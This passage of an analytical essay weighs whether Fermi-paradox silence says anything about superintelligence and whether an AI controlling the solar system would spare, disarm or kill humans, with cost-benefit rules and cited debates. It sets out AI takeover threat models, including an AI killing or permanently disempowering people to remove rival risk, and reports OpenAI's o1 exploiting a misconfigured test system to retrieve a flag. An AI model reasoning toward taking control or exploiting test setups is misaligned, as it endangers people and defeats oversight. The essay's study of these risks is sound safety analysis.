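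The model also depends on humans being early. If planets around small, long-lived stars can't support advanced life, our arrival date is less surprising and we have less need of grabby civilisations to explain it. But the model shows that an empty sky is compatible with superintelligences that expand as fast as they can.

### Reasons to stay small

A preference for staying at home would have to be almost universal to explain the empty sky. Suppose 1,000 superintelligences had arisen close enough to reach us and each had a 99% chance of staying at home. On average, ten would expand, and the chance of an empty sky would be about e^(−10), or 1 in 22,000. Even if each had a 99.9% chance of staying, the chance of an empty sky would be only 37%.

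One proposed explanation for the empty sky is that advanced civilisations gain more from computing efficiently than from acquiring more resources. The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, is lower at lower temperatures, and starlight warms any large structure in the crowded parts of the galaxy. Ćirković and Bradbury therefore expect advanced civilisations to move to the galaxy's cold outer edge, where the number of bits they could erase per joule rises roughly with the square root of the distance from the centre. Such civilisations would be compact, like city-states rather than empires, partly because spreading a mind over light-years would slow it down. In *Against the empire*, Ćirković (2008) also argues that advanced civilisations are more likely to optimise than to expand.

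Cooling a computer from room temperature to the 2.7 K of empty space would let it erase about 110 times as many bits per joule. That is a large gain, but a system could also use cold computers around many of the galaxy's more than 100 billion stars. The comparison with city-states isn't reassuring either, since ancient Greek city-states founded colonies all around the Mediterranean. Ćirković and Bradbury acknowledge that their most controversial assumption is that civilisations everywhere will maximise efficiency. A civilisation that moved to the edge of the galaxy would also have left its home planet.

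A civilisation could wait for the universe to cool instead of moving somewhere colder. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* calls this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot season. In about 1.4 trillion years, the background temperature of space will have fallen to around 3 × 10⁻³⁰ K, and a joule could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. Turning Earth's mass into energy then would support more computing than burning the whole observable universe now. The civilisation could leave the stars shining while it waited, because a typical star loses less than a thousandth of its mass by shining.

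*Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019), by Charles Bennett, Hanson and Jess Riedel, disputes the physics of the hypothesis, arguing that a computer doesn't have to dump its disorder into the background radiation. Plenty of other matter in today's universe isn't yet fully disordered and could absorb one bit of disorder for each bit erased, whatever the temperature, so waiting would bring no special gain.

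Aestivation wouldn't mean staying at home either, because in the original proposal a civilisation expands to secure its resources before it goes to sleep. Civilisations that slept without expanding couldn't explain the silence, because more impatient ones would still be visible.

Daniel Vallstrom's *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns* suggests that extra resources might stop being useful. It defines diminishing returns as benefits that grow more slowly than any root of the resources put in, as a logarithm does. Human well-being seems to rise with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income adds about the same amount of well-being.

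Some computing tasks also have diminishing returns. A chess program that examines every line of play has to consider about 35 times as many positions for each extra move it looks ahead, so 100 billion times as much computing power would let it look only about seven moves further. Backups have diminishing returns too. If each copy of a system independently had a 90% chance of surviving, ten copies would all fail only once in ten billion cases.

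But other goals don't have diminishing returns. A system calculating pi would get nearly twice as many digits from twice as many computers. Even when returns diminish, a small benefit can be worth pursuing if it takes almost no resources. Vallstrom also uses the silence as evidence that old superintelligences are restrained and cooperative, but this assumes that they exist.

The futurist John Smart argues in *The transcension hypothesis* that every sufficiently advanced civilisation turns towards "inner space", by which he means ever smaller and denser computers. In Centauri Dreams' *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021), he expects these computers to end up as something like black holes. He compares this to biological development, in which identical twins grow up much alike although many details of their lives are unpredictable. But twins develop alike because they have the same genes. Civilisations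 on different planets share no such instructions, so there is little reason to expect them all to follow the same path.

Machines might also lack a drive to expand. Martin Rees and Mario Livio argued in Scientific American in 2024 that natural selection favors living things that survive and expand, but that machines designed by other machines needn't have those tendencies. Craig Walton, an Earth scientist, replies in *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* that anything that copies itself with variations is subject to selection. Machines spread across a galaxy would have to adapt to local materials and couldn't keep each other up to date, so they would gradually diverge, and those that spread best would become the most common.

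Walton's argument explains why expansion would continue once it had started, but not why it would start, because a single system that never copies itself has no competing variants for selection to act on. Such a system could still seek energy as a means to its other goals, as Omohundro's chess robot does. Rees and Livio may be right about some machines, but their view explains the silence only if it holds for nearly all of them.

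### Expansion that nobody would notice

Machines could spread through the galaxy without using up its stars. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, argues that once civilisations have a self-sustaining industry in space, expansion takes so few resources and is so useful that they won't all refuse it. He guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years from having such an industry.

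His example is a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light. Its kinetic energy is 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, about as much as the sunlight that falls on one square kilometre in nine hours at Earth's distance from the Sun. A civilisation that launched one probe a year for 10,000 years could reach each of the roughly 10,000 star systems that Ivliev counts within 100 light-years. If each successful probe then built two or three more, there could be between a million and a billion of them within a few million years.

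Ten kilograms may be too little for a machine that has to build others. A 500-tonne replicator like the one Freitas designed would need 50,000 times as much energy to reach the same speed, not counting the fuel to slow down. That is still only as much energy as Earth receives from sunlight in 13 seconds.

The main reason Ivliev gives for sending probes is insurance, since a disaster could destroy a civilisation that lived around only one star. He expresses this as

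pV > c

where p is the chance of such a disaster, V is the value of surviving it, and c is the cost of the probes. Since c is tiny, he thinks that almost any civilisation that cares about its future would send some. This is also his reply to Smart, because a civilisation could do nearly all its computing at home and still send backups elsewhere.

The formula leaves out the danger from the probes themselves. If r is the chance that a probe eventually turns against the system that sent it and destroys it, the condition becomes

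pV > c + rV

When c is close to zero, this means p has to be greater than r. A system that couldn't trust its distant copies might therefore refuse to send them even if they required no resources. Ivliev proposes strict limits on how far probes could copy themselves, which would reduce r. Still, some systems would probably accept the risk, and just one of them could fill the galaxy with probes.

Ivliev expects these probes to be small, stay mostly dormant and avoid living planets, so searches for galactic empires would miss them. The largest search he cites looked for the infrared glow that galaxies would give off if civilisations had turned most of their starlight into waste heat. According to Sandberg and colleagues, it covered 100,000 galaxies and found none where a civilisation could be using more than 85% of the starlight.

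Nobody has searched the solar system closely enough to rule out a few 10-kilogram objects on the Moon or the asteroids. If m is the chance that we would have missed the traces of expansion, the chance that the sky looks empty even though superintelligences expand is

m + (1 − m) × e^(−N)

If m is 90%, the empty sky can raise the odds that such systems stay at home by at most 11%, however large N is. Ivliev concludes that no old civilisation near us ever crossed the threshold, because even quiet probes should have left something behind. By this formula, his conclusion is premature, because the easier quiet probes are to overlook, the less we can infer from not having found one.

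### Would a silent sky be good news for humans?

The empty sky is better evidence about superintelligences with unbounded goals, because they would have little reason to leave most of the starlight unused. If they were common and expanded at moderate speeds, astronomers should have seen some of the galaxies they had taken over. So they are probably not common in the part of the universe we can see.

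What the empty sky means for people depends on why it is empty. If superintelligences usually have bounded goals, they may need little that humans use. If civilisations usually destroy themselves before they can build a superintelligence, or soon afterwards, humans may be in danger too. If civilisations are rare, we can't infer from the empty sky what a superintelligence on Earth would do.

The silence doesn't show that superintelligences usually kill their creators either. A machine that had killed its creators could still expand, so we would expect to see it. The astronomer Michael Garrett has proposed that AI explains the silence, but for that to be true, the AI would have to perish along with its makers or stay small after destroying them. Walton considers the second possibility contrived.

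*"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox* (Berezin, 2018) proposes that the first civilisation to travel between stars destroys all later ones as it spreads, perhaps without noticing them. On this account, we see nobody because we are the first, and our descendants or their machines will destroy the later ones. An empty sky fits this proposal just as well as it fits peaceful civilisations that never leave home.

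### Does silence imply domination?

The online essay *The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination* argues that either humanity is the first civilisation of its kind or something reliably stops civilisations like ours from spreading visibly through space. The essay treats the first possibility as too narrow to be the default and looks for a cause of the second.

The essay suggests that superintelligence explains the empty sky. It argues that a large industry in space requires enormous amounts of computing, and that anyone with that much computing would build a superintelligence before building the industry. Biological civilisations would not limit themselves for millions of years, so the superintelligence must limit them by killing, persuading or forcing them. The essay considers force the most likely, because persuasion would have to work on everyone forever, and killing would explain the empty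 sky only if the superintelligence then stayed small itself. The essay concludes that people should be sceptical of plans for AI that leaves humans in control, and should perhaps try to make domination by AI humane instead.

The essay is right that a single ruler could keep a civilisation small more easily than many independent groups could. If five independent groups each had a 10% chance of choosing to stay small, all five would do so in only 1 in 100,000 cases, compared with 1 in 10 for a single ruler with the same preferences.

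But a system that rules a civilisation won't necessarily stay small. A superintelligence calculating pi might take control of its planet and then expand as fast as possible. The argument also requires nearly every dominating system in the galaxy to limit its own expansion.

Suppose that if civilisations are common, an average of ten should have arisen close enough to reach us. Suppose also that if superintelligences usually take control, each has a 50% chance of keeping its civilisation small, and that if they don't, someone in each civilisation always expands. Finally, suppose that before considering the empty sky, we give only a 10% chance that civilisations are rare. These assumptions all favour the essay's argument.

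| Possibility | Belief before looking at the sky | Chance of an empty sky | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilisations are too rare to have reached us | 10% | nearly 100% | 97% |
| Civilisations are common and superintelligences take control | 45% | 0.7% | 3% |
| Civilisations are common and superintelligences don't take control | 45% | 0.005% | 0.02% |

If civilisations are common, the empty sky makes superintelligences about 150 times as likely to take control as not, so the essay has identified a real effect. But the empty sky also makes it very likely that civilisations are rare, and in that case it has no bearing on whether superintelligences take control. If the chance was 50% before, it is still 50%. Across both cases, the probability that superintelligences take control rises from 50% to only about 51.5%.

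The argument would be stronger if one old civilisation could keep the whole galaxy quiet, because the silence would then not require every other civilisation to choose restraint. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* suggests that a sleeping civilisation would leave machines behind to guard its resources, and that these machines might stop younger civilisations from launching self-copying probes.

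Such guards would have to be hidden throughout the galaxy, so their owner would itself have expanded quietly. Ćirković and Bradbury think that policing the galaxy would never be worth the effort. Even if the guards existed, they would be an outside force limiting humans and human-made machines alike. Their existence wouldn't imply that a superintelligence built on Earth would dominate the people who built it.

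## If it could leave, would it leave humans alone?

Schmidhuber expects machines to go into space because "most of the resources are not in our thin film of biosphere", as he said in a speech covered by TelecomTV. He predicts that AIs will set their own goals and expand where humans can't follow. They would travel by radio at the speed of light and cover the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years.

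Yudkowsky says that effective accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, often argue that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. In their view, machines with the whole Sun to use would have no need to fight over one planet.

That is a good reason to expect machines in space, but a weaker reason to expect them to leave Earth alone. A system that can mine Mercury can also mine Earth, and a company that opens a richer mine keeps its old one running as long as it is profitable.

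### Why a tiny cost can still be too much

Yudkowsky's reply compares a superintelligence to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion. A system with a complete Dyson swarm would give up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its income by leaving a hole for Earth's sunlight. The same share of Arnault's fortune is $77. Arnault wouldn't miss $77, but that isn't enough reason for him to send it to a stranger. His fortune would run out after about two billion such gifts, and there are far more than two billion things he could spend it on.

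Yudkowsky accepts that billionaires give money away, and says that Arnault could easily spend $77 on an expensive cookie if he wanted to. But his wanting the cookie would explain the purchase far better than the size of his fortune would.

Yudkowsky argues only that the size of the solar system can't protect people from a superintelligence that has no concern for them. He isn't trying to prove here that a superintelligence would lack that concern. He adds that if one did care about people, the solar system wouldn't need to be large, because human bodies need only a tiny fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

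He is right about a system that doesn't care about humans at all and about one that cares a great deal. For a system in between, how much it has does matter. Suppose a system would give up at most a millionth of its resources to keep humans alive. It would let them have Earth's sunlight if it had the Sun's whole output, but not if Earth's sunlight was all it had. So it is worth working out how much a system would have to care.

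People might hope to trade for their sunlight instead. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Economists call this comparative advantage. In Yudkowsky's example, each country needs 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, the more productive country needs 26 hours of labour and the other needs 50. If the first makes all the buns and the second makes most of the hot dogs, the first needs only 25 hours and the second 45.

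This calculation assumes that both countries go on existing and keep their land, so it doesn't compare trading with a neighbour to taking the neighbour's land. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but many went to glue factories because their work was no longer worth the cost of their hay. Similarly, humans could buy sunlight from a superintelligence only if they could do more for it with that light than it could do itself. That is unlikely once it has machines that work better than people.

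### A rule for sparing humans

The choice can be written as a rule. A superintelligence spares humans if

w > s + r

Here w, the weight the superintelligence gives to human survival, is the largest share of its obtainable resources that it would give up to keep humans alive. The share it actually has to give up to spare them is s. The expected loss from leaving them able to interfere, r, is the chance that they succeed multiplied by the share of its resources it would then lose. In a 2014 passage that Gallow quotes, Bostrom notes that humans are physical resources and might also be threats. The first point corresponds to s and the second to r.

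An indifferent system has a w of zero, so it spares humans only if it loses nothing by doing so. If s is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ and r is negligible, a w of one in a billion is enough for a system to spare them.

A system might want Earth's matter as well as its sunlight. Earth makes up only about three millionths of the solar system's mass, most of which is in the Sun, but it has half the combined mass of the four rocky planets. Pulling it apart against its own gravity would take 2.2 × 10³² joules, which the Sun emits in less than a week. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm needs only half of Mercury, so a system would need Earth's matter only if it wanted to build much more than that, as one with an unbounded goal probably would.

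Sparing humans could also delay a superintelligence. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an indifferent superintelligence would destroy humanity. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replies in a comment that pollution from rapid industrial growth is a more plausible danger than a Dyson swarm. He guesses that keeping Earth livable would slow the machines down by about a month.

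For a system that plans to settle as much of the universe as it can, a month is a very small loss. Cosmic expansion reduces the 16.6 billion light-years that light leaving today can reach by about one light-year for each year of delay. The volume within reach shrinks three times as fast in proportion, so the share lost per year is

3 × 1 / (16.6 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per month. This agrees with Christiano's estimate that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources.

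The same month's delay could matter far more to a different system. If the system valued each year's results 5% less than those of the year before, the delay would reduce the total value of its future results by 0.4%. If it was racing a rival whose industry doubled every year, the delay would leave it 6% smaller than it would have been.

| What the system gives up | Cost of sparing humans (s) |
|---|---|
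| Energy for human bodies alone, from a complete swarm | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| A month's delay in settling the reachable universe | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Earth's sunlight, from a complete swarm | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Earth's matter, if it could use the whole solar system, including the Sun | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| A month's delay, if it discounts the future by 5% a year | 0.4% |
| A month's delay, in a race with a rival that doubles every year | 6% |
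| Earth's matter, if it could use only the four rocky planets | 50% |

The figure for sunlight therefore applies only to a patient system that has no serious rivals, has finished its swarm, and doesn't want the planet's rock.

### Taking both

Soares's main point about resources is that a superintelligence can use both the Sun and the biosphere, as long as the biosphere yields more energy than it takes to harvest. He adds that it could kill people without touching them, because Earth would freeze if a Dyson swarm took all the sunlight.

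Earth might not freeze. The swarm would have to radiate its waste heat as infrared, and if it lay inside Earth's orbit, much of that heat would still warm the planet. But plants can't grow on infrared, so most people would starve unless the system left a gap for sunlight or supplied lamps. If it took the Sun apart, it would have to supply lamps. The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book discusses this in *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, where machines draw hydrogen out of a star and fuse it in reactors that waste less energy.

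*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a mathematical model of the choice between leaving a place alone and taking what is there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares wanted to test claims such as physicist Frank Tipler's argument that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone.

The model divides the universe into n regions. At each step an agent chooses an action in every region, and some actions use up resources while others produce them. The agent wants the final state of the universe to score as highly as possible on

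U = U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ

where each term depends on the state of one region. The agent is indifferent to a region if that region's term is the same whatever happens there. To represent space travel, the model can make some regions impossible to affect until the agent has spent certain resources on getting there.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan a "cheap lunch" if it returns everything it uses and produces something extra, as a solar panel does. They prove that if such a plan exists in a region the agent is indifferent to, and doesn't interfere with the agent's best plan elsewhere, then at least one of the agent's best overall plans includes taking resources from that region. If those resources would also allow a better result elsewhere, every best plan includes taking some of them.

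The result also covers an agent that cares slightly about the region. Let u be the best score the agent could reach in the rest of the universe without the region's resources, and V a score it could reach with them. Let Δu be the largest difference that the state of the region itself can make to the agent's score. Then every best plan takes resources from the region if

V − u > Δu

This is close to the rule above without r, because V − u is what the agent gives up by sparing the region and Δu is the most it could care about the region.

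They illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn any bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, and it can use one unit to change a 0 to a 1. Suppose humans live in a region the agent doesn't care about, and that region reads 0101. If there are at least four 0s elsewhere, the agent will burn at least three of the humans' four bits and use the energy to change 0s to 1s.

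Making this universe larger doesn't help the humans, because new regions give the agent both more bits to burn for energy and more 0s to spend that energy changing. Even an agent that cares about the humans' region doesn't necessarily help them. If it values 1s there, it will change the 0s to 1s or burn them, so humans who liked 0101 will lose it.

The theorems prove only that the agent takes something from the region, and a single solar panel in the Sahara would count. The toy agent strips nearly everything because the model lets it collect each additional bit without using more resources. On a real planet, the last few resources might not be worth the effort. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think Earth's biosphere is clearly worth it. They estimate that living things hold about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy per square metre of land, ten times what sunlight delivers there in a day. Over all the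 land on Earth, that comes to 1.5 × 10²² joules, which the Sun emits in 40 microseconds. A system with a complete swarm would gain almost nothing from taking this energy, but it would leave the biosphere alone only if doing so meant giving up almost nothing.

The model also assumes an agent that maximises perfectly and knows everything it needs to. David Thorstad lists the paper among the theorems he discusses in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. The mathematics doesn't show that developers will build an agent of this kind, but it does show that abundance elsewhere isn't a sufficient reason for such an agent to hold back. Tipler's argument therefore fails for an agent with no concern for people.

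### How much would it have to care?

Christiano thinks Soares's essay leaves out the most important question, which is whether a superintelligence would care about humans even a tiny amount. If killing them would add no more than a billionth to its resources, even a very slight preference one way or the other would decide whether it killed them.

Christiano points out that most human societies would spend more than a trillionth of their resources on many things that bring them no benefit, such as helping aliens, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods who probably don't exist. For all of humanity, a trillionth is about $100 a year. On the same scale, Earth's share of sunlight corresponds to about $45,000 a year, roughly the price of a new car. He expects AIs to have messy preferences too, and can't think of a plausible account of their psychology that would justify confidence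 that they wouldn't care at all about the civilisation that made them.

He still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. He considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely cause, because seizing resources a few days sooner could decide which AI wins, even though it would barely change the total resources gained. An AI might also want Earth for a giant data centre, or might simply dislike humans, which would make w negative. Another commenter's revised guess is that a takeover by a misaligned AI has about a 40% chance of killing more than half of humanity and a 20% chance of killing more than 99%, though nobody has data from which to derive such figures.

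Soares replies that his essay is only about a system with no concern for humans. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, but he doesn't think this would save the people alive today. Humans who wanted to preserve nature might still redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffered. Similarly, a superintelligence might "preserve" humanity by replacing it with something it preferred.

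In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI can behave nicely 95% of the time without being 95% nice, because it could have many reasons for behaving well now that wouldn't lead it to give humans a share of the future.

The argument that a superintelligence would spare humans if it cared about them even slightly has a serious problem. A system willing to give up a billionth of its resources for humanity would presumably try to get what it values with as few resources as possible, and keeping people alive may take more than the alternatives. If it valued human minds as a collection, it could scan them, kill everyone and keep the records, which would weigh about eight tonnes at the storage density that Olson cites for DNA.

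The problem is smaller if the system cares about what people want. One commenter on Soares's essay suggests that an AI trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of other beings. Respecting boundaries wouldn't give it a reason to create humans if there were none, but it would give it a reason not to interfere with or replace those who already exist. People have a little of this attitude towards animals. Someone who wants the cows in a field to have a good life wouldn't usually be satisfied by replacing them with better-designed cows.

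The kind of care an AI has matters more than the exact size of w, and which kind training would produce is an open question. A billionth of the right kind would be enough to save people from a patient system with a finished swarm, but even a thousandth might not be enough if it were the wrong kind.

Christiano also suggests that humans could bargain indirectly. If people elsewhere in a very large universe kept control of their AIs, they could run simulations of AIs that wrongly believed they had defeated humanity, and reward the ones that were kind. A real AI that had defeated humanity couldn't be sure it wasn't in one of these simulations. If it thought there was a one in a million chance that it was, and expected a reward worth a thousandth of its resources, kindness would be worth a billionth of its resources. That is just over twice what it would give up by leaving Earth its sunlight.

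The calculation works because s is so small, but small probabilities can favour other actions too. An AI might equally imagine a simulation whose operator rewards ruthlessness. Soares accepts that aliens might buy records of human minds from an AI, but he doubts the more elaborate versions of this reasoning, and it would be reckless to rely on them.

### Survival without power

In a middle case between extinction and human control, people survive with a tiny share of the universe's resources and no say over the rest. Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong, calls this permanent disempowerment in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* and considers it likely if development continues on its present path.

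Nesov argues from how humans treat animals. People who care about conservation mostly fail to save species that are expensive to protect, and most cruelty to farm animals is a side effect of getting something useful out of them. A mature superintelligence would have no use for humans, so it would have no such reason to treat them badly, and supporting them would take very little of its resources. If it cared about humans even as much as people would care about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, it would let humans live well. Nesov thinks that training on human writing might produce at least that much concern.

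Chimpanzees seem to be a counterexample. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that they are endangered even though many people try to protect them, because other people want the land and the wood. But a farmer who leaves a forest standing may give up most of the income from that land. In the rule above, s is large for the farmer, even though it is tiny for humanity as a whole. The comparison is therefore most worrying if many separate AIs divide up the solar system and one of them gets Earth.

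Humans could also survive more easily if there were several AIs. If one that controlled 1% of the Sun's output cared about humans, it could trade 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ of its energy to the others in exchange for leaving Earth its sunlight. The others would have to keep to the bargain.

Nesov's outcome does not seem to require w to be close to a particular value. One reader objected that the outcome is fragile, because AIs that valued humans slightly less would let them die and AIs that valued them slightly more would share power. With a finished swarm and negligible r, though, any w between a billionth and a thousandth, a millionfold range, would be enough to save Earth's sunlight but too little to give humans more than a thousandth of the Sun's output.

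A stronger objection is that an impatient superintelligence might turn the biosphere into computers before it had finished the technology for preserving people. Nesov concedes that a sufficiently stingy system could let everyone now alive die and recreate humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. In his terms, the future of humanity would still survive.

Even in the better version, humans would lose a great deal. Nesov notes that about four billion galaxies are within reach, and that people confined to a small part of one could never grow into minds as powerful as the AIs around them. Their civilisation would also run out of energy sooner. He thinks most of the remaining risk of extinction comes before the AIs have an overwhelming advantage.

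### Would disarming people be enough?

A superintelligence may be less concerned with the sunlight humans need than with what humans might do. Soares argues that humans who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might compete with the first for everything it wants. He thinks the first would find killing people easier than securing all its infrastructure against that rival or monitoring people trying to escape its surveillance.

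Suppose there were a one in a million chance that humans would build a rival that took everything from the system. The system's expected loss, r, would then be 10⁻⁶ of everything it had, more than 2,000 times what it would lose by leaving Earth its sunlight. A system that cared enough about people to leave them the sunlight might still kill them to remove the risk.

It could make that risk much smaller without killing them, though. Advanced chips come from a few enormous factories, and large data centres need power stations and give off heat that satellites can detect. A superintelligence could destroy these and prevent people from replacing them. Humanity would survive, but its technology would be permanently restricted.

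The restrictions would need constant enforcement. The human brain runs on 20 watts, so people might eventually learn to build a dangerous AI from a few hidden chips. One commenter on Soares's essay replies that several superintelligent guards for every person would not use much energy compared with human bodies. Ten guards per person, each using as much power as a human brain, would need 1.6 trillion watts. That is twice what human bodies use, but only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output. Christiano likewise estimates that a moderately advanced civilisation could use less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to less than one in a billion.

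Soares's example also becomes less worrying as the first system grows. A new superintelligence on Earth would start with, at most, the power available on the planet. A system with a complete swarm would have over two billion times the power of all the sunlight Earth intercepts, and it would have had years to prepare. The rival would be very unlikely to take everything, so r would fall, as would the chance of anyone building a rival. The argument applies much more strongly to a young superintelligence that depends on a handful of data centres.

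Disarming people would therefore probably work for a system that had already built its swarm, but the system might not choose to do it. An indifferent superintelligence would either guard people forever or kill them once, whichever took less effort. People who expected to die would have nothing to lose by fighting back, but they would pose little risk to a system that far ahead of them. To disarm them instead, the system would need some concern for them, although a very small amount would be enough.

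### Could it have enough?

Smith's bliss point could make the comparison unnecessary. Economists usually assume that some small change would always make a person better off. In the passage quoted by Marginal Revolution, Smith argues that this assumption would fail for an AI that could rewrite its own goals. Such a system would have no use for anything more, so s in the rule would be zero.

In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, also part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that most minds have more than one preference. A diver who runs out of air will fight to reach the surface but won't stockpile oxygen afterwards. The same diver may always want more money, or a better world. A system with even one goal that can never be fully satisfied will therefore always want more, even if its other goals can be satisfied.

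If a system had ten goals and each independently had a 90% chance of being bounded, all ten would be bounded about 35% of the time. With 100 goals, this would happen about once in 38,000 cases. But the chances might not be independent. A training method that reliably produced bounded goals in one area might do so in all of them, and then the number of goals would hardly matter.

The argument also assumes that every unsatisfied preference is equally important. Suppose a system had achieved all its goals except one that made up a millionth of what it cared about. If it then gave up Earth's sunlight, it would lose less than a billionth of a millionth of what it valued. Any genuine concern for people would easily outweigh that loss, but a system with no such concern would still take the sunlight.

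The supplement also illustrates the problem of certainty from Cohen and Hutter's camera example, using an AI that only wants a particular car to be red and builds ever stronger defences against anyone who might paint it blue. A system that wanted to guard one small thing until the end of time would have to prepare for aliens who might arrive in a few million years.

Yudkowsky's evidence that real AIs won't be easygoing comes from o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024. In a computer security test, OpenAI asked the model to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden text called a flag. The software had failed to start because of a bug in the test. The model scanned the network, found another part of the test system that was misconfigured, and used it to start the software with a command that printed the flag. OpenAI had trained o1 to solve hard problems, and Yudkowsky argues that such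 training naturally produces persistence.

He compares this to Stockfish, a chess program that contests every pawn though it has no emotions. A version that conceded a pawn or two when its win was certain would be more complicated to build.

The o1 episode is good evidence that AIs trained to solve problems will look for routes that nobody intended. It is weaker evidence that they will seek unlimited resources, because the task was finished once the model had the flag. Similarly, Stockfish defends its pawns tenaciously, but it stops at checkmate and never tries to acquire another computer.

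Yudkowsky also replies that people who seem content with little have usually never had a chance at anything large, so their contentment doesn't show what they would do with the universe. He and Soares give a milder version of this argument in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*. They ask people who claim to have no grand ambitions whether they would wipe out malaria if a reliable genie offered to do it. Someone who says yes has a large ambition but lacked the power to act on it. This is a fair warning against judging a future superintelligence by the behaviour of present models.

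*Can we just make it lazy?* also raises Yudkowsky's worry that a satisfied system might build a more ambitious helper. A commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* adds that such a helper might keep gathering resources after its maker was satisfied. A satisficer is an agent that stops at a good enough result instead of seeking the best one.

Some bounded goals would avoid this. A system that wants between nine and ten paperclips has a reason not to build a helper that makes as many as possible, whereas such a helper would satisfy a system that wants at least ten. An upper limit on side effects, such as energy used or land disturbed, would be more useful than one on paperclips. Nobody knows how to train a limit like this so that it still holds in a system far more intelligent than its developers. Yudkowsky and Soares expect any such training to produce only a superficial fix that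 disappears as the AI reflects on itself and changes.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes a more modest proposal in *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*. If an AI has unintended preferences that take few resources to satisfy, its developers could satisfy them to give it less reason to cause trouble. Redwood recommends this mainly for AIs that aren't yet powerful. It warns that AIs vastly more powerful than humanity would still be at high risk of taking control, even if their preferences were this easy to satisfy.

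This follows from the rule, because satisfying a system reduces s but not r. A satisfied system may still see humans as the most likely threat to what it has. Smith's other proposal, developing space sooner so that people and AIs compete less, has the same limitation. The system would give up less by sparing humans, but they would be no less of a threat, and it would still have no reason to care about them. Even a superintelligence that would eventually be satisfied could do all the damage before then, since it would have to begin its work on Earth.

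### Machines that come back

Even if a superintelligence left Earth without harming humans, they might later face a different one. The roboticist Hans Moravec described how this could happen in a 1995 interview with Wired. In his scenario, companies would send small colonies of robots to the asteroids, which have plenty of ore and no regulation, and the robots would build factories and copies of themselves. Everything would stay under human control until a company went bankrupt and left its research division in space unsupervised.

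Moravec called what would follow "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". The machines would compete and evolve quickly, turning all the material around them into more machines and powering them with all the available sunlight. He expected little fighting among them, because fighting wastes energy and leaves pieces that a third machine could eat.

That kind of restraint would not protect humans on Earth. The machines would avoid fights that left both sides weaker, but humans would be too weak to do them much damage. Earth would also become more attractive as other supplies ran out. At first, its rock would be a small part of what was available and would take a lot of energy to lift into space. Once the machines had used up Mercury, Venus and Mars, Earth would be the only rocky planet left.

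How much the first superintelligence cared about humans would then matter only if its descendants cared as much. Nesov thinks they would, as long as the AIs were competent enough to keep their values from drifting. That may be realistic for a single system that copies itself carefully, but no such system controls Moravec's robots. If 1,000 independent groups of machines each had a 1% chance per century of losing their concern for humans, about ten would lose it in the first century.

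Those ten would not necessarily destroy Earth, because the other 990 could protect it. Even a few powerful groups that cared about humans could guard the planet using very little of their resources. The danger is greatest if none of the machines that left cared enough to do so. People on Earth could watch them go and think the danger had passed, while every doubling of the machines' industry in space made it harder to stop them from coming back.

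## If it could not leave, would humans be in more danger?

A superintelligence that could never leave Earth would have to give up a much larger share of its resources to spare humans. Under the rule in the previous section, it spares them if w (the share it would give up for them) is greater than s (the share they need) plus r (the expected loss from their interference). For a system with a complete Dyson swarm, s was only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, the share needed to leave Earth its sunlight. A confined system would have only Earth, and people already use a lot of it.

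According to FAO's *Land statistics 2001–2023* (2025), from the UN's food and agriculture agency, the world had 4,800 million hectares of farmland in 2023. A third of this was cropland and the rest was meadows and pastures. Earth's whole surface, including the oceans, is about 51,000 million hectares, so

s ≈ 4,800 / 51,000 ≈ 9%

This is about 200 million times the figure for the swarm. A w of one millionth is enough to spare humans if the system has the Sun's whole output, but on Earth w would have to be 94,000 times as large.

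The 9% doesn't include forests, which cover almost as much land as farms do, or the sea, which people also depend on.

A confined system with fusion power might not need the farmland for energy, but heat would then limit how much energy it could use. Machines could release 10 or 20 times the 1% heat budget before the oceans began to boil away. Keeping to that budget for the sake of humans would mean giving up 90 to 95% of the energy the system could otherwise use.

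### How little land could people live on?

Farming turns sunlight into food very inefficiently. The FAO puts cropland at 0.19 hectares per person. An area that size receives about 350 kilowatts of sunlight on average, 3,500 times the power a human body uses.

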